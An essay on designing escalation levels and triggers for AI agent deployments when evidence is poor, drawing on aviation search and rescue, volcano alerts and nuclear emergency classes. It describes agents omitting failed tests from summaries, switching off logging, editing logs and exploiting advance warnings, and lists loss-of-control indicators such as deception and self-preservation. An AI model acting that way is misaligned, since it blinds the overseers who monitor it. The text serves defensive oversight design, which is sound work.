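# Escalation triggers for AI deployments when information is poor

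## What an escalation scheme is and how poor information weakens it

An escalation scheme is a set of status levels that an organisation agrees in advance, with rules for moving between them and duties for everyone at each level. Air traffic services have one for aircraft that stop answering the radio, and nuclear plants, volcano observatories and public health agencies have their own. Firms that run AI agents can use one too. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks such as editing files or running commands without a person approving each step, so it can do a lot of damage before anyone checks. The people in charge of it often have to act on evidence that is incomplete, old or wrong.

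An escalation scheme has six parts, which are used in order. An indicator is something that people or instruments observe, such as the time since an aircraft's last call or the number of files an agent has deleted. A trigger is the stated condition on one or more indicators that requires a change of level. It often includes a threshold, the value at which the condition starts to hold. Once the trigger condition is met, the operation takes a new status label, a short name such as Alert or Restricted, so that everyone knows which state applies. Each label has a set of actions that each party must take without further discussion. A named person has the authority to declare the level and direct those actions. Finally, the step-down rule sets out what evidence is needed to lower the level and who makes that decision.

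### An aircraft that stops answering

The rules for aviation search and rescue contain all six parts in a few pages. *Annex 12* (2024) of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, defines three emergency phases by what people know. The first is uncertainty about the safety of an aircraft and its occupants, the second is apprehension, and the third is reasonable certainty that they face grave and imminent danger. The triggers are in *Annex 11*, which covers air traffic services. Its 2018 edition gives these conditions and time limits.

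| Phase and code word | What starts it | What the rescue coordination centre does |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty (INCERFA) | No message for 30 minutes after one was due, or after the first failed attempt at contact, whichever is earlier; or no arrival within 30 minutes of the latest estimate | Works with air traffic units to evaluate incoming reports quickly |
| Alert (ALERFA) | Further calls and inquiries bring no news; or no landing within 5 minutes of the estimated time, after clearance to land and with contact still lost; or a fault that makes a forced landing unlikely but impairs the aircraft; or known or suspected unlawful interference, such as a hijacking | Alerts search and rescue units at once and starts any necessary action |
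| Distress (DETRESFA) | Wider inquiries also fail and point to probable distress; or too little fuel to reach safety; or a forced landing that is likely, imminent or complete | Sends units into action, estimates the position and the area to search, notifies the operator and other centres |

The uncertainty phase can begin without anyone seeing smoke or hearing a distress call, because the absence of an expected message counts as evidence after thirty minutes. The US Federal Aviation Administration repeats these conditions almost word for word in *Chapter 3. Emergency Services*. The same reasoning can apply when a program that monitors AI agents stops reporting.

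Air traffic units raise the phase by notifying the rescue coordination centre in a message that begins with the code word. Only the centre can cancel the action it has started, and it must then promptly tell everyone it had called on. If a search becomes impracticable while survivors may still be alive, the centre suspends it and waits for new information. Under ICAO's rules, when nobody knows where the aircraft is, a centre that hears of the emergency and knows of no other centre acting on it takes responsibility and then confers with its neighbours. Unless they agree otherwise, responsibility normally goes to the centre for the region where the aircraft last reported its position.

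On 8 March 2014 people did not follow this scheme. Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, with 239 people aboard, vanished from controllers' radar displays just after Kuala Lumpur had handed it over to Ho Chi Minh City. According to the timeline in ICAO's *Case Study*, the Vietnamese controllers told Kuala Lumpur at 01:39 Malaysian time that they had no voice contact with the aircraft. Under the thirty-minute limit, the uncertainty phase therefore had to be declared by 02:09. Kuala Lumpur's rescue centre issued a distress message at 06:32.

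Controllers had bad information for much of the delay. According to the *Safety Investigation Report* (2018) of the Malaysian ICAO Annex 13 Safety Investigation Team for MH370, Kuala Lumpur passed on word from the airline at 02:03 that the aircraft was in Cambodian airspace. Ho Chi Minh City answered that the planned route crossed only Vietnamese airspace, and that Cambodia had no contact with the flight. At 02:37 Kuala Lumpur nonetheless relayed a latitude and longitude from the airline, along with its report that MH370 was still flying. These positions were wrong because the airline's tracking display had been showing a projection of the flight since the aircraft's data link dropped. The airline explained this at 03:30. The distress message came three hours later, so the false positions cannot account for the whole delay. The investigators also found that an assistant without the proper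 training was covering the planning desk, and they concluded that controllers at both centres had failed to start the phases as the rules required.

Wicks (2016), in *Asia/Pacific SAR Plan*, a presentation by one of ICAO's regional officers, called the thirty-minute time limit an inappropriate standard inside radar coverage. That seems right, since controllers there can notice a loss within moments. But the two centres had also agreed on a tighter limit, which gave Ho Chi Minh City five minutes after the estimated handover to report that contact had failed. Its controllers missed that limit as well.

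### A firm with 400 agents

An invented firm runs 400 AI agents to maintain its customers' software, and it uses four status levels. Under Normal, the agents do their full work, which includes writing changes to customers' code and servers. Under Watch, they keep the same permissions, but engineers read more of what they do, and read it sooner. Under Restricted, the agents lose write access, so they can still inspect code and propose repairs but cannot apply them. Under Stopped, no agents run. The firm also has a monitor, which is a person or program that watches an AI system and raises alerts. In this case, it is a program that reads the agents' logs. An engineer on duty has the authority to declare a level.

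Published proposals for AI have a similar structure. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026), a governance framework for high-stakes AI systems, pairs each escalation level with an example trigger and an operational response. Its triggers include persistent disagreement and escalating uncertainty, so uncertainty is itself a reason to escalate, as it is with INCERFA.

### Five ways for the evidence to go bad

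Degraded information is evidence that is missing, late, ambiguous, contradictory or open to manipulation by the monitored system. These five problems need separate names because they call for different fixes.

Missing information is the simplest kind of poor information. Suppose the firm's logging service crashes and the monitor receives nothing from thirty of the agents. The dashboard shows no alerts for them, just as it would on a quiet night. A gap is worse when software hides it, as the airline's tracker did. Some gaps are permanent. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which a developer can see that its model helped someone with a weapon, or that a copy of the model has leaked, but cannot see any harm that follows, because it happens outside the developer's systems. A trigger that requires confirmed harm will not fire on the developer's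 own data. The paper describes triggers as the top layer of three, which depends on definitions, which in turn depend on data that somebody actually holds.

Information that arrives late delays escalation, even when it is accurate. For example, a customer reports on Thursday that an agent deleted billing records on Tuesday. By then, the firm has spent two days at Normal when it should have been at Restricted, and the agent has kept working for other customers.

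Information is ambiguous when an accurate observation has more than one explanation. The monitor records an agent opening two hundred files of passwords and access keys within an hour. The customer may have asked for all its keys to be replaced, but theft would look the same. More of the same data won't show which explanation is right, so the engineer needs context, most obviously the customer's original request.

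Information is contradictory when two sources cannot both be right. For example, the monitor flags an agent for writing to a server outside its assignment, but the server's access log shows no such write. The engineer now has to find out which of the two is faulty, as well as what the agent did. Until the fault is found, neither the monitor nor the log can be trusted much about the other 399 agents.

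In the fifth kind, which has a weaker parallel in aviation, the system being monitored may shape the evidence about itself. Agents at the firm write summaries of their own work, and busy reviewers read the summaries instead of the logs. If an agent's summary leaves out a failed test, the reviewer sees no sign of the failure. The agent need not intend to deceive, since a training process that rewarded tidy reports could produce the same omission. This kind is hard to handle because the errors may consistently make the work look better than it is, so reviewers who collect more summaries become more confident without learning more about the work.

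### Why decide in advance

The simplest reason to set triggers in advance is time. An agent with write access can alter many files while three managers look for 15 minutes to meet, and if they haven't already agreed on what counts as serious, they will spend the first part of the meeting deciding that.

A subtler reason to write triggers in advance is that people are under pressure to explain warnings away. Nearly every warning has an innocent explanation, and the people who interpret it are often the ones who would face the consequences of a stop, such as a missed deadline, a call to the customer, or embarrassment if nothing was wrong. Each innocent explanation may be reasonable on its own. Writing the trigger months earlier lets people decide what should halt a project before anyone knows whose project it will be. This only helps if the trigger isn't changed later, and AI developers have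 revised their own safety commitments.

An escalation scheme is also needed to get several parties to act alike, as the response to MH370's disappearance shows. The Malaysian ICAO Annex 13 Safety Investigation Team for MH370 counted seventeen exchanges about the missing flight between the control centres in Kuala Lumpur and Ho Chi Minh City over some five hours. In one of the last, at 06:14, Kuala Lumpur asked whether Ho Chi Minh City had activated search and rescue. Singapore was responsible for search and rescue in the airspace where the handover took place, but Kuala Lumpur had not told it that the aircraft was overdue. Singapore's controllers learned that something was wrong from Hong Kong, at about five in the morning. Although all of these centres were making inquiries, a declared emergency phase would have given them a shared status, with duties attached, so that none had to guess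 what the others had done.

### The objection from unforeseen cases

People write escalation triggers with certain incidents in mind, and the next incident may not resemble them. Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention, then applied them to ten documented incidents. The criteria worked reliably for sudden, severe events in which the AI's role was easy to identify, but less well for harm that accumulates. In one incident, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour at its peak, and any single image might rate only 2 or 3 on a severity scale where 4 is the threshold. The incident escalated because another criterion allowed the assessors to group related cases. Even then, it did not reach 4 in any one category of harm under the scale's quantified descriptors. Gomez and colleagues were testing their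 own framework in a desk exercise, so the results show where fixed criteria can fail but give little indication of how often they do.

Fixed rules also cause false alarms. If the invented firm moves to Restricted whenever an agent deletes more than five hundred files in an hour, a customer's planned clean-up will trigger the move.

One answer is that anyone on duty may raise the level without a trigger, even on a hunch, but must raise it once a trigger has fired. This lets staff respond to unforeseen dangers, but it also means accepting some needless alarms. The first part of this rule appears in ICAO's *Annex 11*, whose triggers apply "without prejudice to any other circumstances" that make a notification advisable.

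The aviation rules let a controller set a trigger aside, but only with evidence that the aircraft is safe. The uncertainty phase does not apply when "no doubt exists" about the aircraft's safety. Most alert triggers do not apply when evidence would allay apprehension, though suspected hijacking always does. The distress phase does not apply when there is reasonable certainty that the aircraft is not in grave and imminent danger. MH370 shows the weakness in these exceptions. The airline's report that the aircraft was in Cambodian airspace reached Ho Chi Minh City six minutes before the latest time at which the uncertainty phase was due. Strictly, the exception did not apply, because Cambodia had no contact with the aircraft and so doubt existed. But reassuring evidence is easy to accept at two in the morning. The firm would do better to raise the level first and then consider any reassurance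 under the step-down rule, which requires a named person to judge it.

### When raising the level is itself dangerous

The one-directional rule is based on the assumption that a needless alarm does little harm. This is true of the uncertainty phase, when the rescue centre only has to help evaluate reports quickly. The firm's move from Normal to Watch is similar because it takes up reviewers' hours. There is no good reason to let anyone decline either of them.

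Moving an agent to Stopped can itself cause harm. An agent may be halfway through converting a customer's database when the order comes, and cutting it off could leave the data unusable. Another may be closing a security hole that attackers already know about. The harm in these cases comes from the action, so the firm can change the action and keep the trigger. It can define Stopped as going to a safe state, the condition a system enters when it is unclear whether continuing is safe. For the database, that could mean reversing the unfinished conversion and then halting, with a limit of a few minutes so that the agent cannot keep working on the pretext of finishing up.

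Announcing an escalation can itself cause harm. Under ICAO rules, a suspected hijacking or other unlawful interference puts the aircraft in the alert phase, and air traffic units must notify the rescue centre. Yet controllers may not mention the nature of the emergency over the radio unless the aircraft has mentioned it first and they are certain that doing so will not make matters worse. This keeps them from alerting people who might react badly. The firm faces a similar risk if its agents, or an intruder who has taken control of one, can read the channel where it posts its status. If a notice says that write access will end in ten minutes, the agent or intruder has ten minutes to use it. The engineer should remove the access before posting the new status.

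Separating the label from the announcement does not solve the problem in every case. When a state puts its military forces on higher alert, a rival can watch the preparations and may mistake them for the start of an attack, whatever anyone announces. In such cases, a duty to raise the level is hard to defend, except for steps that only gather more information.

A trigger that never stops firing also causes problems. Gomez and colleagues point out that some harms from AI, such as psychological harm among a small share of a very large number of users, happen all the time and everywhere. If a scheme treats them as a permanent trigger, the raised level soon becomes meaningless, but if it leaves them out, it cannot register them at all. Forbidding people to ignore a trigger makes this worse. Gomez and colleagues propose a trigger based on an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution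 of the harm.

So the rule against ignoring a trigger holds without exception only where moving up a level causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. At higher levels, the firm can let the engineer choose between protective actions (moving to Restricted now, or to Stopped once the database is safe), as long as staying at the old level is not an option.

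## Choosing the levels and what each label says

The designer of an escalation scheme must decide what its status labels mean. A label can describe the condition of the hazard ("minor eruption"), give the probability of harm ("eruption likely this week") or name the action that people must take ("evacuate the valley"). Readers who see only a word or colour on a status page can easily mistake one kind of label for another.

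### The same event under three kinds of label

The choice matters because an event can rank high on one of these scales and low on another. Suppose the invented firm with 400 agents has three surprises in one morning.

| What happens | Condition label | Probability label | Action label |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes 2,000 files from a test copy that engineers discard every night | Severe deviation from its task | Harm very unlikely | Carry on |
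| An agent reads an access key for a hospital's live database, which its task does not require | Slight deviation from its task | Harm possible | Remove write access |
| Logs from thirty agents stop arriving | Unknown | Unknown | Inspect the agents' servers directly |

The mass deletion is the worst event of the morning under condition labels, although nobody needed the files. It is minor under action labels, and the access key matters more. Action labels work best when information is poor, as the silent agents show. An engineer who doesn't know the condition of those agents or the probability of harm can still choose an action and name it. For example, the label "Restricted" is true as soon as the engineer removes write access, whatever set off the alarm.

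Action labels also leave a lot out. A customer who reads "Restricted" learns that the agents can no longer change its code, but not whether they have already damaged it.

Three of the firm's labels (Watch, Restricted and Stopped) describe what people do. Normal means only that no trigger has fired, but a customer may read it as a finding that the agents are behaving well.

Volcanology has unusually direct evidence on how people read such labels, because researchers have interviewed both the scientists who set alert levels and the officials who act on them. *Volcano alert level systems* (Fearnley and Beaven, 2018) reports that New Zealand's levels describe what the volcano is doing, US levels describe the hazard, and those of Japan and Indonesia address the risk and the response. The only international standard is a colour code for aviation. *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world*, from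 the World Organization of Volcano Observatories (WOVO), attributes the variation between countries to differences in the volcanoes, in how well scientists can monitor them, and in what colours and levels mean to local people.

### One standard for five American observatories

The aviation code began with a near-disaster in December 1989, when a Boeing 747 lost power in all four engines during the eruption of Redoubt in Alaska. The plane glided down 4 km before the crew restarted the engines, about 1 km above the nearest peaks. The scientist in charge of the Alaska Volcano Observatory wanted a simple way to tell airlines what the volcano was doing. Fearnley and Beaven quote an email in which the scientist recalled presenting the idea to a staff meeting of perhaps thirty people. The scheme grew into a six-by-six matrix to satisfy all the specialists there in earthquakes, mudflows and ash.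 After the meeting, its designers went back to four colours.

In 2006 the US Geological Survey (USGS) replaced the local schemes at its five volcano observatories with two national ones. One uses four words for ground hazards (Normal, Advisory, Watch and Warning), and the other uses four colours for aviation, from green to red. *Volcanic Alert Systems*, from the German earth science platform ESKP, gives a reason to keep them separate: a large, fast debris flow can threaten a valley while producing hardly any ash.

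The USGS required its volcano alert levels to fit eruptions of every size, style and duration, to work as well when activity was falling as when it was rising, to be equally useful on the ground and in the air, and to preserve the notification procedures that already worked. These requirements are mostly about use, and they don't specify whether a level describes what the volcano is doing now or what it may do next.

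The gap between what scientists meant by a volcano alert level and what users understood caused trouble. Fearnley and Beaven drew on 93 interviews from 2007 to 2009 with observatory scientists and with users such as emergency managers, park managers and aviation officials. Scientists regarded a level as a concise description of eruptive activity, while users took it as a measure of urgency and used it to decide how quickly to read the accompanying report and how many staff to call in. So users could take an accurate statement about a volcano to mean something different, without anyone making a mistake.

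Orange, or Watch, was the most problematic level because it covered both a volcano that might be about to erupt and one that was already erupting without much danger. Staff in Alaska and Hawaii described a commercial pilot who knew orange from Alaska, where it suggested a possible ash eruption. On a flight to Hawaii, the pilot saw that Kilauea was at orange and expected a diversion or an ash advisory. There was neither, and the aircraft landed normally. Kilauea was erupting, but its ash plume was so small that it only affected low flying close to the volcano. The opposite error, underestimating the danger, is more worrying. People in Hawaii who live with a permanent orange may stop paying attention to it, and the label will not change if the volcano becomes more dangerous within the same level.

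Users also said that observatories waited until they were more certain to issue a level, because a level counted as an official warning under US law. One US Forest Service employee complained that during the unrest of 2004, officials debated the wording of a statement while the employee just wanted to hear that something had changed. People shared information by telephone in the meantime, partly because calls did not count as official warnings.

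*Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system* (Fearnley, 2011) found that observatories applied the common standard differently, and that scientists weighed social and environmental risks as well as volcanic activity when they changed a level. Fearnley and Beaven conclude that the levels are useful mainly for prompting discussion. They suggest simplifying them into a scale of urgency, which would show users how much attention to give and leave the details to conversation. The interviews are good evidence of how people understood the labels, but they do not measure whether anyone made better decisions, and they cover only the USGS scheme.

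The firm can copy this only in part. Its engineers can telephone a customer, but some programs will also read its status page, such as a customer's system that refuses all changes while the label is Restricted. These programs have only the label to work from, so it has to be complete without anyone explaining what "orange" means that day. This is another reason for the label to name the action.

### New Zealand compares five foundations

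From 1995 to 2014, New Zealand used a volcanic alert scheme with six levels, 0 to 5. For *Communicating the status of volcanic activity*, Potter, Jolly and colleagues (2014) interviewed 19 scientists and 13 users about the scheme. They also observed staff at GNS Science, the institute that sets the levels, over about three years that included several eruptions.

Most people were fairly satisfied with the scheme but named specific faults. It had one table for frequently active volcanoes and another for reawakening ones, so two volcanoes could have the same number while behaving differently. Readers disagreed about the word "significant". Some users assumed the numbers were evenly spaced, with the step from 1 to 2 as large as the step from 4 to 5, though nobody had said what the spacing measured.

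The frequently active volcanoes also lacked a level for serious unrest. They normally sat at level 1, and one scientist complained that there was "nowhere to go until it erupts". Scientists could put a forecast in the written bulletin instead, but some users did not open a bulletin when the number had not changed, since they assumed it only confirmed the current level. These users could therefore miss a forecast that an eruption was imminent.

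Potter and colleagues then compared five foundations (things the levels could describe). Seventeen people ranked them from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The table gives the average ranks.

| What the levels describe | Nine scientists | Eight users | A difficulty that came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current volcanic activity | 1.89 | 3.00 | Users struggle to turn it into decisions |
| Processes in the magma underground | 2.78 | 3.00 | It implies that scientists always know where the magma is |
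| Hazard, such as the likelihood of volcanic flows reaching a place | 2.78 | 2.75 | Readers may confuse it with hazard maps |
| Risk to society | 4.44 | 3.63 | Estimates are very uncertain |
| Activity during unrest, then the extent of the danger zone during an eruption | 3.11 | 2.63 | Changing zones means reissuing maps |

The scientists clearly preferred to report activity. The users' averages were close together, and with eight people, one changed vote could reorder them. Users also ranked risk last, which is more surprising because risk is closest to what they have to decide about. Potter and colleagues suggest that people distrusted the uncertainty and had little experience of such a scheme. New Zealand's users also wanted to compare volcanoes, which a risk scale would not let them do, because the same eruption would get a low level on an uninhabited island and a high one under a city.

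The new scheme, in force since July 2014, has a single table based on current activity, with the likely hazards listed beside each level. It still has six levels, but now two of them cover unrest (minor, and moderate to heightened) and three cover eruptions. GNS Science also attached past cases to the levels. For example, it uses White Island in late July 2012 to illustrate level 2 and White Island in early August to illustrate level 3. This is an easy way to clarify words such as "moderate", and the firm could do the same with its own incidents.

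Users and most of the scientists also wanted forecasts in the levels. Forecasts were left out because a useful one needs a time limit and an expected size, and wording general enough for every volcano would have neither. GNS Science could not use action labels either, because other agencies in New Zealand have the authority to order a response. The firm does not have this constraint, because its engineer on duty both reads the evidence and has the power to remove an agent's access.

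Even condition labels can turn into action labels in practice. Potter and colleagues observed scientists voting on a volcano's alert level. Their task was to classify the volcano, but they knew what users would do at the next level and also considered those consequences. When activity was close to a boundary, some hesitated to vote for a rise in case it caused what they saw as an inappropriate response, while others voted for it as a precaution.

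### Do levels claim too much?

In *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels* (2017), Papale argued that these problems are not only about wording. Volcanic processes have no natural steps that correspond to alert levels. People divide them into steps so that they can attach actions to them, so a scientist who raises the level is in effect ordering those actions. Most countries have not given scientists a mandate to do this.

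He also argues that levels imply more predictive skill than volcanologists have. The levels' definitions mix observations ("elevated"), interpretations ("unstable") and predictions ("imminent"), with no numbers to separate a "slight" change from a "moderate" one. Much of the volcanic system is out of sight, and part of its behaviour would remain unpredictable even with better instruments, but a reader who sees a clear colour assumes that somebody knows what is happening underground.

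Papale wants scientists to publish probabilities, with the uncertainty in each, and to leave the thresholds for action to officials. His example is a 2014 exercise that simulated a crisis at Campi Flegrei, a volcanic area beside Naples, in which daily forecasts gave the estimated probability that magma was causing the unrest and that an eruption would occur within a week. Officials could still use alert levels if they defined the levels themselves. He makes an exception for aviation and for thinly populated areas. Diverting an aircraft does so little harm compared with losing one that even a small probability justifies it, so a crude colour code is enough.

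Fearnley and Beaven agree with him that scientists should not decide alone on matters such as evacuation. They doubt that science and practical judgement can stay separate once scientists have to explain themselves to people who need to act, and they recommend long-standing contact between the two groups instead of stricter separation. Pallister, Papale and colleagues (2019), in *Volcano observatory best practices (VOBP) workshops*, report partial agreement after three meetings that brought together most of the world's observatories. They recommend giving forecasts as probabilities, in numbers or words depending on the audience. They also keep alert levels, because a simple message means people in danger don't have to analyse the uncertainties themselves. Who should issue the levels is still disputed, though most of the observatories at the meetings issue their own.

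I don't read this as a defeat for either side, because an official can use a probability to help make a decision and a level to tell everyone else what was decided.

The distinction helps the firm too, but Papale's warning about predictive skill is a reason for the firm to avoid probability labels. A firm that has run agents for a year may have had only two serious incidents to learn from, whereas volcanologists can draw on records of past eruptions. A status page that read "12% chance of data loss" would imply far more knowledge than one that read "Restricted". The engineers can still estimate probabilities internally, with wide ranges, when they decide where to set a trigger.

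### Two public schemes that failed to inform

In 2002 the US government introduced five colours for the threat of terrorism, from green (low) to red (severe). The national level never went below yellow, so the two lowest levels were never used. An emergency manager cited by Fearnley and Beaven said that long spells at one level had made the system meaningless. A task force of the Homeland Security Advisory Council reviewed the system in 2009, found that public confidence in it was too low, and recommended cutting the five levels to three. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced the colours with alerts that describe a particular threat and have an end date. Most people could do nothing with a colour because it gave them only a rough probability, with no place, time or required action.

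In 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) used six pandemic phases that tracked how far a new influenza virus had spread. Phase 5 required sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region, and phase 6 also required them in a country in another region. WHO declared phase 6 for H1N1 influenza on 11 June 2009, while describing the pandemic as moderate in severity. The declaration was correct under the rules, but many people took the highest phase to mean the greatest danger. An independent review committee led by Harvey Fineberg reported in 2011 that the phases were needlessly complex and that WHO lacked a consistent measure of severity. The committee recommended simpler phases and a separate way to assess severity.

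Among AI agents, too, a widespread problem can easily be less severe than one that affects a single agent. Sixty agents may make the same harmless formatting error while one agent sends a customer's records to a stranger. Ranking these problems by the number of agents affected would put the formatting error first.

### Warning levels for loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, applies a warning method from the intelligence services to AI. It defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. In this method, an indicator is a behaviour that would be a warning sign, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. The paper lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception,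 self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour.

Five warning levels sit above a Level 0 for normal operation. All of them are condition labels.

| Level | What the institute's wording requires | What two readers could take differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no indicators observed in research, testing or production | How hard anyone has to have looked |
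| 1 | Indications only in research environments or controlled evaluations | Whether a trial with a few customers is an evaluation or production |
| 2 | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that converge on one indicator; behaviour in deployment stays sporadic | "Isolated" within one firm, one model or the whole world |
| 3 | Multiple production incidents with consistent patterns across deployments or uses | Whether two incidents are "multiple", and how alike they must be |
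| 4 | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm | What share counts as "widespread", and whether one condition is enough or all must hold |
| 5 | Fundamental compromise of control; corrective measures ineffective; harm at scale with few ways to contain it | How many failed corrections make the measures "ineffective" |

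Suppose that three of the firm's 400 agents switch off a logging tool in the same month, each while working for a different customer. Three engineers agree on these facts but choose different levels. The first calls the behaviour isolated, because the other 397 agents did not do it, and chooses Level 2. The second chooses Level 3 because the same behaviour appeared in three deployments. The third regards switching off a log as concealment and chooses Level 4.

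In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the levels, explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether the situation can, in theory, still be reversed. The wording of the two levels does not mention reversibility. She also places converging signals at Level 3, whereas the written levels put three or more indicators in a single case at Level 4. Reversibility would be easier for an engineer to check than "widespread", at least for damage to files, by restoring a backup and seeing whether it works.

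The lower levels depend on what people have published. If two laboratories release studies that find the same kind of deception, the level can rise from 1 to 2 even though no AI system has changed. If a developer stops testing or keeps its incidents private, the level stays low. The evidence also has no time limit, so it is unclear how the level could ever come down.

The Institute for Security and Technology reports that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, academic research and production. On the institute's own wording, that rules out Levels 0 and 1. The choice among Levels 2, 3 and 4 depends largely on how one reads "isolated" and "widespread". Readers could not tell from the number whether AI systems had become more dangerous or researchers had looked harder.

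A level can reasonably reflect what people know. The uncertainty phase for missing aircraft does, but a missing message raises that level, whereas missing evidence keeps the level low in the institute's scheme. One remedy is to publish the amount of monitoring beside the level. Without that figure, three incidents in 10,000 agent tasks followed by six in 40,000 would look like a doubling, though the rate has halved.

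### Rules for levels, wording and confidence

The firm should have one level for each different set of duties. It should merge levels that carry the same duties, and add one if engineers keep wanting a response between two levels, as New Zealand's scientists did before an eruption. Four levels are enough for the firm because each changes how closely people review the agents or what the agents may do. Customers may need fewer levels. At Popocatépetl in Mexico, emergency managers have had seven levels and the public three, according to Fearnley and Beaven. The firm's customers mostly need to know whether agents can change their systems, so its public page could show Normal and Watch as one status.

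Each label should have one meaning. A level that can mean either a forecast or an observation will have the same problem as orange, so forecasts should go in a separate message with a time limit. When a level lists several conditions, the firm should state whether any one is enough or all must hold. It should also replace words of quantity with a number, a period and a population. For example, "isolated incidents" could become "one or two incidents in thirty days among the firm's own agents". Where no number fits, the firm can use a past case to illustrate what the word covers. It can keep the label Normal if it prints the definition beside it: agents have full permissions, and no trigger has fired.

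Confidence in the data needs its own mark. Without one, Watch could mean that an agent is behaving oddly or that the engineers cannot see what it is doing, and those situations call for different work. The firm could use three marks:

- Full: logs have arrived from every running agent in the last five minutes, and a sample matches the servers' own records.
- Partial: some logs are missing or late, or two sources disagree.
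- None: the monitor is not working.

A status line would then read "Normal, data partial: 370 of 400 agents reporting at 14:05". It includes the time because a page that has stopped updating otherwise looks the same as one on which nothing has changed. A poor data mark must never be a reason to delay raising the level. The mark "full" also has to depend on records that the agents cannot edit, because otherwise an agent could get the best mark by writing tidy logs.

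## Writing triggers that can be checked at the time

In the example of the disabled logging tool, three engineers agreed on the facts but chose three different levels, because each had to decide what "isolated" or "concealment" meant. A checkable trigger doesn't require that judgment. Two people on duty with the same evidence should reach the same answer within minutes, without facts that only a later investigation would uncover. American nuclear plants have used such triggers for decades.

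### Readings and time limits at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, sets out four emergency classes in its *Emergency Classification*. The limits in the table are federal exposure levels for deciding when to protect the public.

| Class | What has happened or may happen | What the declaration starts |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | A possible loss of some of the plant's safety margin, or a security threat | Operations staff get ready and handle information systematically |
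| Alert | An actual or possible substantial loss of safety, or an attack that could threaten staff or damage equipment; any release stays far below the limits | Emergency staff stand ready; outside authorities receive current information |
| Site Area Emergency | Actual or likely major failure of functions that protect the public; any release beyond the site boundary should stay below the limits | Response centres open, monitoring teams go out, and evacuation staff take up their posts |
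| General Emergency | Actual or imminent substantial damage to the reactor core, or loss of physical control of the plant to attackers; releases may exceed the limits off site | Protective actions for the public, planned in advance |

These definitions explain what each class is for, but they contain words that people could argue about, such as "substantial" and "major". Each operating plant must therefore also have emergency action levels, which NRC's *Emergency Action Level Development* describes as "pre-determined, site-specific, observable triggers" for placing the plant in a class.

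A good example comes from NEI's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. A plant declares an Unusual Event if it releases radioactive gas or liquid at more than twice its permitted limits "for 60 minutes or longer". This trigger has four parts:

- The indicator is the measured release, for instance the reading on a radiation monitor in a vent.
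- The value is twice the limit, and the limit is a number in the plant's own documents.
- The duration is an hour, which keeps a brief spike from setting off a declaration.
- The plant mode is the state of the reactor, such as running at power or shut down for refuelling. This action level applies in every mode, but others apply only in some, because a reading that is normal during refuelling may be alarming at full power.

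Nobody has to know why the release is happening. If operators cannot tell when it began, the guidance is to assume that the hour has already passed, which prevents an argument about timing.

A trigger can be checkable and still not be worth keeping. NEI (2024) deleted this action level from the next revision of the guidance, and the NRC has since added that revision to its list of acceptable methods.

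Once a plant meets an action level, its staff have 15 minutes to declare the emergency. Plants word this limit differently, which matters when information is poor. Cooper Nuclear Station in Nebraska starts the clock when operators have indications available that the plant has exceeded an action level. Arkansas Nuclear One (ANO) expects staff to classify an emergency as soon as they can recognise the conditions, and in all cases within 15 minutes once the conditions are present "and have been recognized". If an alarm appears at 03:00 and nobody reads it until 03:40, the declaration is due at 03:15 under Cooper's wording. On a literal reading of ANO's outer limit, the 15 minutes start at 03:40. The invented firm should copy Cooper and start the clock when a record reaches its monitor, because otherwise the deadline for an unread alert would never start to run.

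Observable triggers have not produced constant emergencies. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports 29 Unusual Events and three Alerts in 2013, and nothing more serious. This is one old year, but it suggests that the lowest emergency class can have sensitive triggers without always being in force.

The firm can't copy the numbers so easily. Engineers know a great deal about how reactors fail and have instruments to detect failures, but the firm has run agents for only a short time and will have to guess many of its first values.

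### Ten AI incidents and eight criteria

The stress test by Gomez and colleagues (2026) is the closest thing to a trial of such triggers for AI. An assessor works through its criteria in order. The criteria are designed for use above the level of a single firm, but a firm would face the same difficulties in using them.

| Criterion | What the assessor asks | What the answer can do |
|---|---|---|
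| 1. Causation | Was AI a causal factor, and how confident is anyone of that? | "No" discards the incident |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example as military? | "Yes" discards it |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | "Yes" escalates it, even without known harm |
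| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents within a set period? | "Yes" groups them into one case |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it on a five-point scale? | Level 4 (severe) or above can lead to escalation |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries to work together? | Together with Level 4 harm, "yes" escalates it |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Counts as a separate reason for concern |
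| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share? | "Yes" leads to an alert |

The criteria lead to one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed. For each of the ten incidents, Gomez and colleagues asked whether the criteria would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence at different times. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

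| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked state group used Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up spying on critical infrastructure | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Grok users made sexual images of people without their consent | Escalate | Severity of the grouped cases |
| Researchers opened an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert | Near miss; little actual harm, but potentially severe |
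| Chatbot users at several providers suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severity of the grouped cases |
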